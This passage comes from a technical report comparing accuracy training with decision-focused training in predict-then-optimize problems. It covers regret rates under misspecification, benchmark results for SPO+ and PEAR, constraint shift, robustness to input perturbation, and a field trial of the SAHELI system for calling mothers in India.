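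The predictor is x − θ, where θ is the only parameter to learn and its true value is 0. With θ = 0.2, the user chooses wrongly whenever x is between 0 and 0.2, and a mistake at x adds 2x of regret on average. Integrating 2x times the density of x, which is 1/2, over that interval gives an expected regret of θ²/2, or 0.02.

Least squares estimates θ as the average x minus the average y. With n records, this estimate has variance σ²/n, so the expected regret of accuracy training is σ²/(2n). Decision training picks the θ with the lowest total cost on the records. Its regret has no such simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of many sample sizes from 32 to 2,048, with σ = 1. On a log-log plot of regret against sample size, the slope was −1.02 for accuracy training and −0.669 for decision training. Halving the regret therefore takes about twice as many records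 with accuracy training and nearly three times as many with decision training.

### Why the distant records help

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to values of θ that lead to the same decisions on the data. If two neighboring records have x = 0.03 and x = 0.05, every θ between 0.03 and 0.05 has the same training cost, so training on decisions gives no basis for choosing among them. Squared error still varies with θ in that range.

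These gaps can't account for much of the regret on their own, though. With 1,000 records, a typical gap is 0.002 wide, and an error of that size in θ costs about two millionths. When the costs contain no noise, the gaps are the only obstacle, and the regret of decision training then falls as fast as 1/n². (Accuracy training has no regret at all in that case.)

Noise is the main reason decision training does worse here, because moving θ changes the training cost only through the records whose decisions it flips. Suppose we compare θ = 0.1 with the correct value of 0 on 1,000 records. The two values lead to different decisions on about 50 records, whose true costs average 0.05. Switching z from −1 to 1 on a record adds twice its cost, so the wrong θ should raise the total by about 5. But noise in those 50 costs typically shifts the total by about 14, so the wrong θ looks better more than a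 third of the time. Accuracy training uses all 1,000 records to estimate θ and typically misses by only 0.03.

The same comparison explains the slope. An error of size t raises the expected total cost by an amount proportional to nt², while the noise is proportional to √(nt). The two are equal when t is about 1/n^(1/3). Regret is proportional to t², so it falls as 1/n^(2/3). The exponent of −2/3 is close to the simulated slope of −0.669.

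As in the rainfall example, distant records help only because the model is well-specified. Every predictor in the family is a line with a slope of 1, so a cost recorded at x = −0.9 is evidence about where the line crosses zero. Liu describes the trade-off as filtering. Judging predictions only by the decisions they lead to discards much of the information in the data, which helps when that information would mislead the model but otherwise slows learning.

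### How fast regret falls in general

For linear problems of any size, Hu and colleagues first prove a bound that doesn't separate the methods. They assume that costs are bounded and that the model family contains the true average costs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of either method is then at most a constant times

√(ν/n)

where ν measures how complex the model family is. A linear model that predicts the times on 40 streets from five features has a ν of at most 200. For any method that picks from a fixed set of decision rules, there is also some problem on which its regret is at least of order 1/√n, even though the set contains the best rule.

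This bound is pessimistic because it allows for problems in which the best two decisions are almost tied most of the time. A margin condition limits how common these near-ties are. Let Δ(x) be the extra expected cost of the second-best corner of the feasible set when the features are x. The condition requires that, for every δ > 0,

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ) ≤ (constant × δ)^α

A larger α means fewer near-ties, and α = 0 allows any number of them. In the one-feature example, Δ(x) is proportional to the distance of x from zero, so halving δ halves the share of near-ties and α is 1. α is also usually 1 when the features vary smoothly and the average costs are linear in them. If the second-best decision is always worse by some fixed amount, α can be arbitrarily large.

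Under this condition the two methods separate. Again leaving out logarithmic factors, Hu and colleagues prove that regret falls at least this fast:

| Near-ties | Accuracy training | Decision training |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1/n^(1/2) | 1/n^(1/2) |
| α = 1 | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) |
| α = 2 | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/n^(3/4) |
| Any α | 1/n^((1+α)/2) | 1/n^((1+α)/(2+α)) |

The accuracy column follows from the same argument as the smooth bowl in the first section. A well-specified model's prediction error shrinks like 1/√n, and it can change the decision only where Δ(x) is about that small. The share of such cases is about 1/n^(α/2), and each adds about 1/√n of regret, so multiplying the two gives the rate. The decision column comes from balancing signal against noise, as in the one-feature example.

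Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the decision column if it assumes only that the best decision rule is among its candidates. Accuracy training does better because it makes a stronger assumption, that one of the candidate models predicts the average costs correctly. The proof also requires that a model with a small average error have a small error at almost every x, a condition that linear models and decision trees generally satisfy.

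When the model family is misspecified, accuracy training loses its guarantee. Exact regret minimization still converges to the best decision rule the model family can produce, though that rule may be poor.

### Changing the model instead of the loss

Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on the 40-street grid, where average travel times were a degree-5 polynomial of five features. They used between 50 and 1,000 records and repeated each test 50 times. They used SPO+ as a stand-in for decision training because minimizing regret exactly was too hard.

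Accuracy training had lower regret than SPO+ when the model included all the polynomial terms it needed. SPO+ did better when the model included only the five raw features, though the decisions were still poor. The third model used a Gaussian kernel, which can approximate almost any smooth curve. With accuracy training, its regret fell toward zero and was only slightly higher than that of the correct polynomial. SPO+ did worse on the kernel model, perhaps partly because above 500 records Hu and colleagues could no longer solve the SPO+ problem directly and used stochastic gradient descent instead.

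The kernel result matters for the choice between methods, because a user who suspects that a model is misspecified can replace the model and keep the squared error. But flexibility has a price in data. If the average costs have β derivatives and there are p features, the guaranteed rate for accuracy training becomes

1/n^(β(1+α)/(2β+p))

With two derivatives, five features and α = 1, the exponent is 4/9, which gives a slower rate than the pessimistic bound for a well-specified simple model. A slightly wrong simple model could therefore do better until the sample is large. Some users also need a model that people can read, such as a shallow decision tree. Hu and colleagues consider decision training useful for these models because they are nearly always misspecified.

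*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) interprets the paper's theory as suggesting that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified, but it reports that its own decision-focused loss is competitive whether or not the model is misspecified.

### Every percentile of regret

Many costs are nonlinear. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare the methods when the expected cost is smooth and nonlinear. Accuracy training here is maximum likelihood, which fits a whole probability distribution to the data. If the model is well-specified, regret falls as 1/n with either method, where n is the sample size, so the comparison depends on the distribution of regret multiplied by n.

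Suppose a shop loses 9 for each unit of demand it can't meet and 1 for each unit left over, so its best order is the 90th percentile of demand. Demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the shop's model correctly assumes this but has to learn the mean. With accuracy training, the shop estimates the mean by averaging past demands and orders 1.28 more than that average. With decision training, it picks the mean whose order would have cost the least on those demands, which amounts to ordering their 90th percentile.

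With many records, the order from accuracy training has a variance of 1/n around the best order, and the order from decision training has a variance of 2.92/n. Close to the best order, regret is proportional to the square of the error, so every percentile of regret, including the median and the 99th, is 2.92 times as high with decision training as with accuracy training.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this ordering is general. In large samples with a well-specified model, the chance that regret exceeds any given level is no higher for accuracy training than for decision training. This relation, called first-order stochastic dominance, is stronger than a lower average because it rules out accuracy training doing better on most samples but much worse on a few. It holds because maximum likelihood, in large samples, reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precisely a parameter can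 be estimated from data, and because regret near the optimum is a quadratic function of the estimation error.

The result extends to problems with constraints and with features. Its basic version assumes that the model has no more parameters than the decision has components, which excludes most neural networks. With more parameters, different parameter values could lead to the same best decision, so the data would not be enough to identify the true values.

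The paper also covers sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the records. When the model is well specified, sample average approximation does no better than decision training, and in the shop example the two methods are the same.

When the model is misspecified, the whole order reverses. Suppose the shop's demand really has a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy training still adds 1.28 to the mean when it should add 2.56, so the shop pays about 26% more than it needs to, however many records it has. Decision training overstates the mean by 1.28 and so orders the right amount. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that, in general, as the data grows without limit, the regret of accuracy training settles at a level at least as high as that of decision training, while the regret of sample average approximation goes to zero.

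### How wrong the model has to be

Under these theorems, even the slightest misspecification can reverse the ranking when data is unlimited, but with a limited number of records, a small error in the model may matter less than noise.

If the standard deviation of demand is really 1.1 and not 1, a shop using accuracy training orders 0.13 units too few, which costs it about 0.014 per period no matter how much data it collects. Decision training avoids this loss, but its order varies more from sample to sample. Large-sample formulas give a break-even point of about 120 records, above which decision training does better.

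Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a theory in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. To compare misspecification with noise, which shrinks like 1/√n, they let the misspecification also shrink as the number of records, n, grows. They don't mean this assumption as a description of real data.

| Misspecification compared with noise | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
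|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Accuracy training | Decision training | Sample average |
| Similar | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | Sample average | Decision training | Accuracy training |

In the middle row, bias decreases and variance increases from accuracy training to decision training to sample average approximation. Lan and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks several products, with two kinds of misspecification. Decision training had the lowest regret of the three when misspecification and noise were similar in size, and the results for the other rows also matched the theory.

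The kind of misspecification matters as well as the amount. Lan and colleagues derive a formula for the bias and show that some errors in the model have almost no effect on the decision. In one of their examples, a normal model is fitted to non-normal data that differ from the model, to a first approximation, only by a shift in the mean. The estimated mean absorbs the shift, so accuracy training loses almost nothing. An error in the spread is different, because a model that learns only the mean cannot correct it.

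*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) keeps the misspecification fixed and derives bounds for finite samples. It finds that decision training has a "double benefit" when the model is misspecified. Its regret settles at a lower level and fluctuates less around that level, by an amount of order 1/n, where accuracy training can fluctuate by 1/√n. The second benefit arises because decision training estimates the parameters with the lowest expected cost in the model family. The cost curve is flat at that minimum, so a small error in the parameters hardly raises the cost. Accuracy training usually estimates a point where the curve slopes, so the same error changes the cost more.

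A remaining term of order 1/n favors accuracy training when the model is nearly right, and it can determine how often very large regrets occur. With a slightly misspecified model, accuracy training may produce very large regrets less often, even though decision training's regret settles at a lower level.

These results suggest that, for a given imperfect model, decision training improves relative to accuracy training as records accumulate. This is a little surprising, because decision-focused learning seems like a way to make the most of scarce data by concentrating on the predictions that matter. The experiments by Schutte and colleagues in the previous section fit this pattern. On their noise-free path task, where the linear model was badly misspecified, SPO+ had 44% less regret than accuracy training with 100 records and 74% less with 1,000.

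### Benchmarks with a badly misspecified model

The benchmarks in the PEAR paper by Lee and colleagues show how much training on decisions can help when the model is wrong. Each test used 1,000 training records and noise-free costs. An earlier section reported the accuracy of the linear predictors in these tests. The table gives the average regret of their decisions as a percentage of the best achievable objective value.

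| Task | Degree | Accuracy | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.104 |
| Path | 4 | 1.967 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| Path | 6 | 6.561 | 2.281 | 2.138 |
| Path | 8 | 15.428 | 4.403 | 4.246 |
| Knapsack | 2 | 0.351 | 0.291 | 0.287 |
| Knapsack | 8 | 2.285 | 0.763 | 0.437 |

At degree 2, the linear model is nearly right, and on the path task the difference between accuracy training and SPO+ is smaller than the variation between seeds. At degree 8, SPO+ removes 71% of the regret on the path task and 67% on the knapsack task. Cutting avoidable travel time from 15% to 4% would justify a lot of extra work for a company that routes vans every day with a model it can't easily improve.

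Not every decision-focused method gets this benefit. On the path task, the differentiable black-box method had a regret of 0.509% at degree 2, nearly four times that of accuracy training, and 14.8% at degree 8, barely better than accuracy training. The perturbed-optimizer method was also worse than accuracy training at degree 2 but much better at degree 8. Decision-focused training also takes longer. On the path task, accuracy training finished in under 9 seconds on average, while SPO+ took more than 40. On the knapsack task, SPO+ hit the 10-minute limit at every degree, so it might have done better with more time.

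Lee and colleagues then added noise by multiplying each cost by a random number, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 at the highest noise level. At that level, regret on the path task was 20.7% for accuracy training, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for PEAR. On the knapsack task, it was 3.24%, 1.77% and 1.58%, respectively.

On the path task, SPO+ beat accuracy training by 10.2 percentage points with heavy noise and 11.0 without noise. On the knapsack task, the margins were 1.47 and 1.52 points. Noise seems to worsen both methods' results by about the same amount, probably because much of the effect is bad luck that no forecast could avoid.

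This is reassuring for decision training, but the test conditions favored it. Lee and colleagues describe the noise as a form of misspecification, but it averages 1, so it doesn't change the average costs. They also ran the noise tests only at degree 8, where theory favors decision training. In theory, accuracy training should win when the costs are noisy and the model is nearly correct. Zhang and colleagues' comparison in the previous section, where SPO+ raised the regret of a linear model trained on 100 records, is closer to that case.

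The PEAR paper also includes a portfolio test on real stock prices. Normalized regret was 90.8% with accuracy training, 85.4% with PEAR, and between 87% and 88% with two other decision-focused methods. But the decision-focused results varied by about 7 points between seeds, so the test is weak evidence for any of these methods. Regret was high under every method, so most of the difference between a good portfolio and the best one in hindsight was evidently unpredictable.

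### Quantities that rise and fall together

The arguments for accuracy training so far depend on the model predicting the right quantity. It may not be doing so when the cost is a product of quantities that rise and fall together, such as travel time and demand in the first section's example.

Cameron and colleagues measure the possible loss with the price of correlation, a concept from stochastic optimization. This is the cost of a plan that treats the uncertain quantities as independent, divided by the cost of the best plan. When each quantity can only be yes or no, they prove that the plan from accuracy training costs exactly that many times as much as the best plan.

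The worst-case ratio can be very large. In one network-flow problem, where the planner makes some decisions before d uncertain quantities are known and others afterward, it grows like 2^d. In a related problem of covering uncertain demands, it grows only a little more slowly than √d. Decision training finds the best plan in both problems. It can't always do this, because it still passes the optimizer a single number for each quantity, and sometimes no set of single numbers leads to the best decision.

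Cameron and colleagues also simulated choosing where to build facilities, with perfect forecasts of average travel time and average demand. The advantage of decision training over accuracy training grew as the correlation between travel time and demand increased.

A planner who notices the problem can fix it without decision training, by predicting the product of time and demand directly. The objective is linear in this product, so the optimizer needs only its average. Decision training protects planners who don't notice the problem. Cameron and colleagues found several published applications that multiply quantities likely to be correlated, including work on transit and ride-sharing, but the raw data weren't available for any of them, so it is unknown how much the mistake worsens decisions in practice.

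### Phone calls to new mothers in India

Nearly all of this evidence comes from theory or simulation. The best-known field test of decision-focused learning is SAHELI, a system that helped the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN decide which mothers health workers should call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the project's five years.

ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can get a woman listening again, but there are only enough workers to call a small fraction of the women each week.

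SAHELI classifies each woman as engaged or not engaged each week. She counts as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses the details she gave at registration, such as her age, education and income, to predict how likely she is to be engaged next week from either state, with or without a call. From these four probabilities, the system computes a Whittle index, a priority score that reflects how much a call now would improve her long-term engagement. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

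Accuracy training fits the four probabilities to the recorded sequences of engaged and unengaged weeks. Decision training has no regret to minimize, because nobody knows how a woman who wasn't called would have responded to a call. The researchers used off-policy evaluation instead, which estimates how well a new calling policy would have done from records made under an old one. Inverse probability weighting, described in the previous section, is a method of this kind. Each training step runs through the same chain:

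1. The network predicts the four probabilities for each woman.
2. A differentiable function turns them into Whittle indices.
3. The indices define a calling policy that changes smoothly as they change.
4. Off-policy evaluation estimates the engagement that this policy would have produced.

The gradient of that estimate then flows back through every step to the network. Training a model to maximize an estimate also tends to inflate the estimate, for the reasons given in the previous section, so only a field trial could show whether the policy worked.

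The trial randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks. The policy for choosing whom to call came from accuracy training in one group and decision training in the other. The researchers measured engagement drops by adding up, week by week, how far the number of engaged women had fallen from its starting level.

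The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Compared with that group, the accuracy-trained policy prevented 181 drops, or 10%, and the decision-trained policy prevented 560, or about 31%. Each of the 1,800 calls added roughly a tenth of a week of listening under the accuracy-trained policy and three tenths under the decision-trained policy.

A threefold difference with the same number of calls is the most direct evidence that decision training can help outside a simulation. The result also fits the theory, since a model that describes a new mother's life with two states and a few registration details is almost certainly misspecified.

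But this is a single trial, and Verma and colleagues give no significance test for the difference between the two policies. An earlier pilot with 23,003 women gives some reason for caution. An accuracy-trained policy in that pilot cut engagement drops by 32% over seven weeks compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while the same general approach cut them by 10% in the later trial. The women and conditions differed, but the gap between these two results is as large as the gap between the two kinds of training.

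SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and has reached more than 350,000 mothers. A later study of 34,453 women compared the health behavior of those whom the decision-trained policy had selected and health workers had called with that of similar women who received no calls. Among women who completed an interview, those who were called scored higher on taking calcium after delivery (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041) and on knowing their baby's birth weight (0.836 against 0.766, p = 0.008). The difference for iron tablets was less certain (0.283 against 0.234, p = 0.098). These results are evidence that the calls helped, but the study had no accuracy-trained group, so it did not test whether decision training chose better than accuracy training which women to call.

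## What happens when the decision problem or the data change after training?

Most of the experiments so far tested models on new cases of the problem used in training. After deployment, a van company may win a customer in another part of town, which changes the routes its van can take even though traffic behaves as before. Traffic itself may change when a bridge opens. Someone may also feed the predictor false readings that lead to a bad route.

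New traffic patterns and false readings can mislead any predictor, but constraint shift, a change in which decisions are allowed, is a particular problem for decision-focused models. When costs are linear, a predictor that outputs the exact averages leads to the best decision under any constraints, and an imperfect predictor trained for accuracy keeps some of this protection. By Liu's bound, regret is at most the prediction error times the diameter of the feasible set, which is the greatest distance between two allowed decisions. New constraints can change the diameter but not the error. Training on decisions doesn't limit the error, so low regret under the old constraints doesn't guarantee low regret under new ones. Learned models of an environment have a similar problem when the reward changes, as a later section explains.

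### A road that never mattered

Suppose a van makes daily trips from a depot to a market. Four one-way streets connect the depot, the market and a farm:

| Street | True time | Decision-trained prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to market | 10 | 10 |
| Depot to farm | 14 | 40 |
| Farm to market | 12 | 40 |
| Market to farm | 9 | 5 |

The direct trip to the market takes 10 minutes and the trip through the farm takes 26. The model predicts 10 and 80, so the van still takes the faster route. Regret and the SPO+ loss are both zero, so training can't reduce either by changing these predictions.

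Then the farm becomes a customer. The predicted times are 40 minutes by the direct road and 15 through the market, so the van goes through the market. The trip actually takes 19 minutes, and the direct road would have taken 14. If the predictions had been within a minute of the true time on every street, the van would have taken the direct road.

The two bad predictions have different causes. The street from the market to the farm isn't on any sensible route to the market, so its predicted time never affected a decision during training. The street from the depot to the farm is on an allowed route, but training only required that route's total predicted time to be high enough. More records of trips to the market wouldn't fix either error, even if they included the true times on all four streets.

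### Reversing half the streets on a grid

Lee and colleagues tested constraint shift by training predictors under one set of constraints and scoring them under another, with costs generated the same way. The table shows regret, in percent, for the most misspecified setting (degree 8). The knapsack columns give capacity as a share of the total weight of all items. Training used a capacity of 50%.

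| Training method | Path, original | Path, new direction | Knapsack, 50% | Knapsack, 30% | Knapsack, 70% | Knapsack, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.29 | 4.25 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.76 | 1.98 | 1.19 | 3.07 |
| Perturbed optimizer | 5.2 | 32.3 | 1.06 | 2.66 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
| Differentiable black-box | 14.8 | 31.1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.85 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.35 | 7.20 | 1.54 | 5.40 |
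| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 | 1.63 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

On the path task, accuracy training went from the highest regret to the lowest, though its own regret barely changed, while SPO+'s regret rose about tenfold. The reversal doesn't depend on severe misspecification. At degree 2, where a linear model is nearly right, SPO+'s regret rose from 0.12% to 9.38%, while accuracy training's stayed at 0.14%.

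In Lee and colleagues' appendix, the van crosses the grid from the top left to the bottom right in training. In the test, it goes from the bottom left to the top right, and the 20 vertical streets reverse direction. They describe this shift as swapping the origin and destination, but it is a different change. Swapping the endpoints and reversing every street would only give the same routes driven backwards, with the same totals.

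Reversing only the vertical streets exposes errors that were undetectable in training. As an earlier section showed, adding five minutes to both streets into a junction and subtracting five from both streets out of it doesn't change the total time of any route in the original direction. If each street keeps its predicted time when its direction reverses, a van that arrives from the west and turns north now uses two streets whose predicted times are each five minutes too high, so the turn looks ten minutes longer than it is. Arriving from the south and turning east looks ten minutes shorter than it is.

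Lee and colleagues suggest that existing decision-focused methods "memorize optimal paths rather than learning transferable cost structure". The claim that they don't learn transferable cost structure is well supported, but "memorize" is misleading. The models had low regret on 500 new cases in the original direction, which they couldn't have achieved by storing the best paths from training. They had learned how conditions affect the choice among those routes, which wasn't enough to determine the cost of each street.

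The accuracy of the predictions supports this explanation. At degree 8, the methods rank in almost the same order by squared error under the original constraints as by regret in the new direction. Accuracy training is first in both rankings, PEAR second and LAVA last. At lower degrees, the perturbed optimizer did better than its squared error would suggest, perhaps because much of that error came from the scale of its predictions, which doesn't affect the route.

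LAVA may have done so badly because it is tied most closely to the original feasible set. It computes the neighboring corners of that set in advance and uses them in training instead of calling the optimizer repeatedly. PEAR had the lowest regret of the decision-focused methods, probably partly because it adds a small part of the ordinary prediction error to each update. But the paper varied the size of that part only under the original constraints, so its contribution to this result is unknown. The claim that PEAR also degraded least is doubtful at degree 8, where its regret rose by 17.2 percentage points and the differentiable black-box method's rose by 16.2.

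### Changing the size of the knapsack

When the knapsack's capacity fell from 50% to 30%, accuracy training had higher regret than every decision-focused method except LAVA. Lee and colleagues say that accuracy training "degrades more substantially" in this case, and they think this is because the knapsack problem depends on the ranking of items, which decision-focused training captures better.

But accuracy training was again the most stable method in relative terms. Its regret rose to 1.86 times its earlier level, compared with 2.6 times for SPO+ and 3.7 times for PEAR. Most of the decision-focused methods still had lower regret after the shift because they had started with much lower regret.

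The structure of the task helps explain why so much of the lead survived. Suppose four items of equal weight are worth 10, 8, 3 and 1, and the knapsack holds two. Predictions of 8, 10, 1 and 3 put both pairs in the wrong order but still select the best two items. If the knapsack holds only one item, the same predictions select the item worth 8, for a loss of 2. If it holds three, they select the item worth 1 instead of the one worth 3, also for a loss of 2. Training needs to separate the items just above the cutoff from those just below it, and a new capacity moves the cutoff. But the optimizer still compares items by value and weight, so much of what the predictor learned remains useful. On the grid, by contrast, the new direction changes which sums of street times the optimizer compares.

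A large enough change in capacity can still remove the advantage of decision-focused training. At a capacity of 90%, the task is mostly to decide which few items to leave out, and decision-focused training at 50% put little weight on ranking the worst items correctly. Accuracy training beat every decision-focused method except PEAR at all four polynomial degrees. At degree 2, its regret was 0.141%, compared with 0.140% for PEAR and 0.444% for SPO+.

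### Allowing an investor to bet against stocks

For the portfolio test, Lee and colleagues trained return forecasts for an investor who couldn't short-sell stocks. They then allowed short-selling, which lets the investor profit when a stock falls. The table shows regret, in percent, for different limits on the short position in each stock. QPTH and CvxpyLayers are software packages that differentiate through the optimizer.

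| Training method | None allowed | Up to 10% | Up to 30% | Up to 50% | Up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8 | 119.9 | 126.4 | 130.6 | 138.3 |
| PEAR | 85.4 | 124.1 | 136.5 | 142.6 | 153.4 |
| QPTH | 87.9 | 129.3 | 145.5 | 152.4 | 162.4 |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4 | 129.8 | 149.0 | 156.9 | 167.6 |

Accuracy training had the highest regret before the change and the lowest after it. Its lead over PEAR grew from 4 to 15 points as the limit loosened. All the methods did poorly in absolute terms, with regret above 100%, which means the shortfall exceeded the value of the best portfolio in hindsight.

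The likely cause is the bias described earlier, which leaves forecasts too pessimistic for stocks already at zero weight. When short-selling is allowed, such a forecast leads to a large bet against the stock. Here too, the four methods rank in the same order by squared error as by regret when short positions of up to 10% are allowed.

Training on several decision problems at once can remove some of this freedom. The survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues describes two designs by Tang and Khalil. One network predicts a single cost vector for every task, while the other shares its early layers across tasks but predicts a separate vector for each. The single vector should offer more protection against constraint shift, because the same street time has to work for trips to both the market and the farm. According to the survey, however, neither design trains the model to generalize to tasks it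 hasn't seen.

### When the costs themselves change

A change in the data can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, even when standard measures treat the two cases alike. Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, give an example in which a user picks the best item from a list. Each item has a feature x between −1 and 1, and its value is

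10(x³ − γx)

where γ differs between datasets. The user needs decisions for γ = 0.65 but has only enough data to train models for γ = 0 and γ = 1.2. The predictor is a straight line. At γ = 0, value rises with x, so the line slopes upward and the user picks the item with the highest x. At γ = 1.2, the most valuable items have negative x, and the fitted line slopes the other way. At γ = 0.65, the best items are again those near x = 1. The model from γ = 0 therefore has no regret on the new data, while the other has a regret of nearly 4.

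A standard distance between datasets, based on features and values, rates the two sources as equally close to the target. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the cases in one dataset with those in the other. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues add a term to the cost of each match:

cost = a × feature difference + b × value difference + d × |g(z; y) − g(z′; y′)|

where g(z; y) is the quality of the best decision z for values y, and a, b and d are weights. In tests on three tasks, this distance better predicted how well a model would transfer. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) proposes another decision-based distance, for stochastic optimization problems.

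The same distinction matters when a user has to decide whether to replace a decision already in use. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, illustrate this with the boundary between two police districts. If demand grows evenly everywhere, a standard test will detect the change, but the old boundary is still the best one. If the same demand moves to one corner, the boundary may need to change. Their method, RADAR, tests whether

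average cost of the current decision − average cost of the best decision

exceeds a chosen tolerance under the new data. The planner's original priorities may be unknown, for instance how much officers' workload counted against response time. RADAR estimates them by finding the priorities under which the old decision was closest to optimal. It then uses half of the new data to find a better decision and the other half to compare the two. Keeping the halves separate avoids the optimizer's curse.

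### Training for the worst plausible data

Some researchers try to prepare the predictor before the data change. Distributionally robust decision-focused learning minimizes the average cost under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

minimize over θ: max over P in B of E_P[ f(w\*(ĉ), c) ]

where f is the cost of the decision and B contains every distribution considered close enough to the training data. The difficulty lies in choosing B.

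Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) argue in *3D-Learning* that the usual measures of the difference between two distributions work badly. KL divergence rules out any outcome that had zero probability in training. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, allows new outcomes, but the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, and approximations can be too cautious.

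Wen and colleagues use a diffusion model instead, a type of model that learns to produce realistic data by reversing a process that adds noise to real examples. Its loss measures how well it fits those examples. B contains the distributions that the diffusion model can produce while keeping this loss below a budget ε. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the diffusion model to produce data on which the current predictor leads to costly decisions, with a penalty that grows when the loss exceeds ε.
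2. Generate a new dataset from the adjusted model.
3. Train the predictor to make good decisions on that dataset.

The budget also limits a KL divergence, but with the two distributions swapped. The generated data can therefore include workloads that never occurred in training, but a model that left out the real workloads would exceed the budget.

In the test, an operator reserves computing capacity for language models. If it reserves too little, it has to reject requests or shorten answers, and if it reserves too much, it wastes energy. The predictors were trained on 751 sequences of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure service in 2023. The table shows regret, in percent, on five of the seven test sets and the average over all seven.

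| Test data | Distance from training data | Ordinary DFL | KL limit | Wasserstein limit | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.0001 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Conversations, 2024 | 0.0961 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Code, 2024 | 0.1011 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 27.8 |
| Code, 2023 | 0.1459 | 39.9 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| Code, both years | 0.1565 | 68.3 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
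| Average of all seven | | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.5 | 16.4 |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set. The Wasserstein method did no better than ordinary DFL on the set furthest from the training data, where it should have helped most. A test set's distance from the training data was also a poor predictor of regret. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 coding traffic were almost equally far from the training data, but ordinary DFL had six times as much regret on the coding traffic.

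These results don't clearly show that 3D-Learning works by protecting against distribution shift. It cut regret by 60% on the 2023 conversations, which hardly differ from the training data, and by 54% on the most distant set. A method that mainly protected against shift should help more as the shift grows. The generated data may have helped by giving the predictor more varied examples, which would also explain why adding random noise to the training data lowered average regret to 29.2%.

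Training on decisions contributed little to the improvement. Wen and colleagues also trained 3D-Learning with squared error instead of the decision objective, and the decision-trained version was only 6.1% better on average. It was slightly worse on three of the seven sets, including the most distant one. The table doesn't include an ordinary model trained for accuracy, so it can't show whether distribution shift degrades the performance of decision-focused models more than others.

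The method took 4,900 seconds to train, compared with about 2,100 for ordinary DFL, and used 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with less than 35 megabytes. Once trained, it took no longer than ordinary DFL to make predictions. The user also has to choose the budget ε. A small budget keeps the generated data too close to the training data, while a large one trains the predictor for situations that will never occur.

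### Deliberate tampering with the inputs

An attacker can look for the small change in the inputs that does the most damage. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and accuracy training against attacks of this kind, and described the study as the first such comparison. Both attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input feature by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises a chosen loss:

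new input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

One attack raised prediction error and the other raised regret. Regret gives no useful gradient, so the second attack used the smooth substitute for regret that each method had used in training.

The attacks did the clearest damage on a knapsack problem based on Irish electricity prices. Models that had low regret before the attack held up best when it targeted prediction error and worst when it targeted regret. The reverse was true of models that started with high regret. All the methods held up fairly well on a portfolio problem and on finding shortest paths across maps from the video game Warcraft.

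Farhat noticed that predictions were close to the true values on the portfolio and map problems but far from them on the knapsack problem, and hypothesized that a model is robust when it finds good decisions without straying from the true values. This is plausible because a model's predictions can lead to the right decision while barely favoring it over a wrong one, and a small change in the input could then reverse the choice. But three problems are too few to establish the link, and they differ in many other ways. For example, the map problem used a deep image network, while the other two used linear models.

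The attack on regret may also make some methods look safer than they are. If a method's substitute gradient is a poor guide to regret, an attack that follows it will do little harm, although a better attack might succeed. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and attacks that take many small steps are usually stronger. The results are best read as an early lower-bound estimate of the damage an attacker could do.

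### Updating the predictor as costs change

A company that sees the true costs soon after each decision can keep training its predictor. In each round, it observes the features, predicts the costs, makes a decision, sees the true costs and updates the predictor. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) prove what they describe as the first guarantees for this setting, where the relationship between features and costs may change in every round.

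The guarantees compare the user's total cost over T rounds with a benchmark. Static regret uses the best single set of parameters for all the rounds, and dynamic regret uses the best parameters for each round separately. (Both differ from the regret used elsewhere in this report.)

Capitaine and colleagues propose an algorithm for each benchmark, and both smooth the optimizer during training. One chooses parameters that would have done well over all past rounds, with some random noise added. Its average static regret per round shrinks like

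1/T^(1/4)

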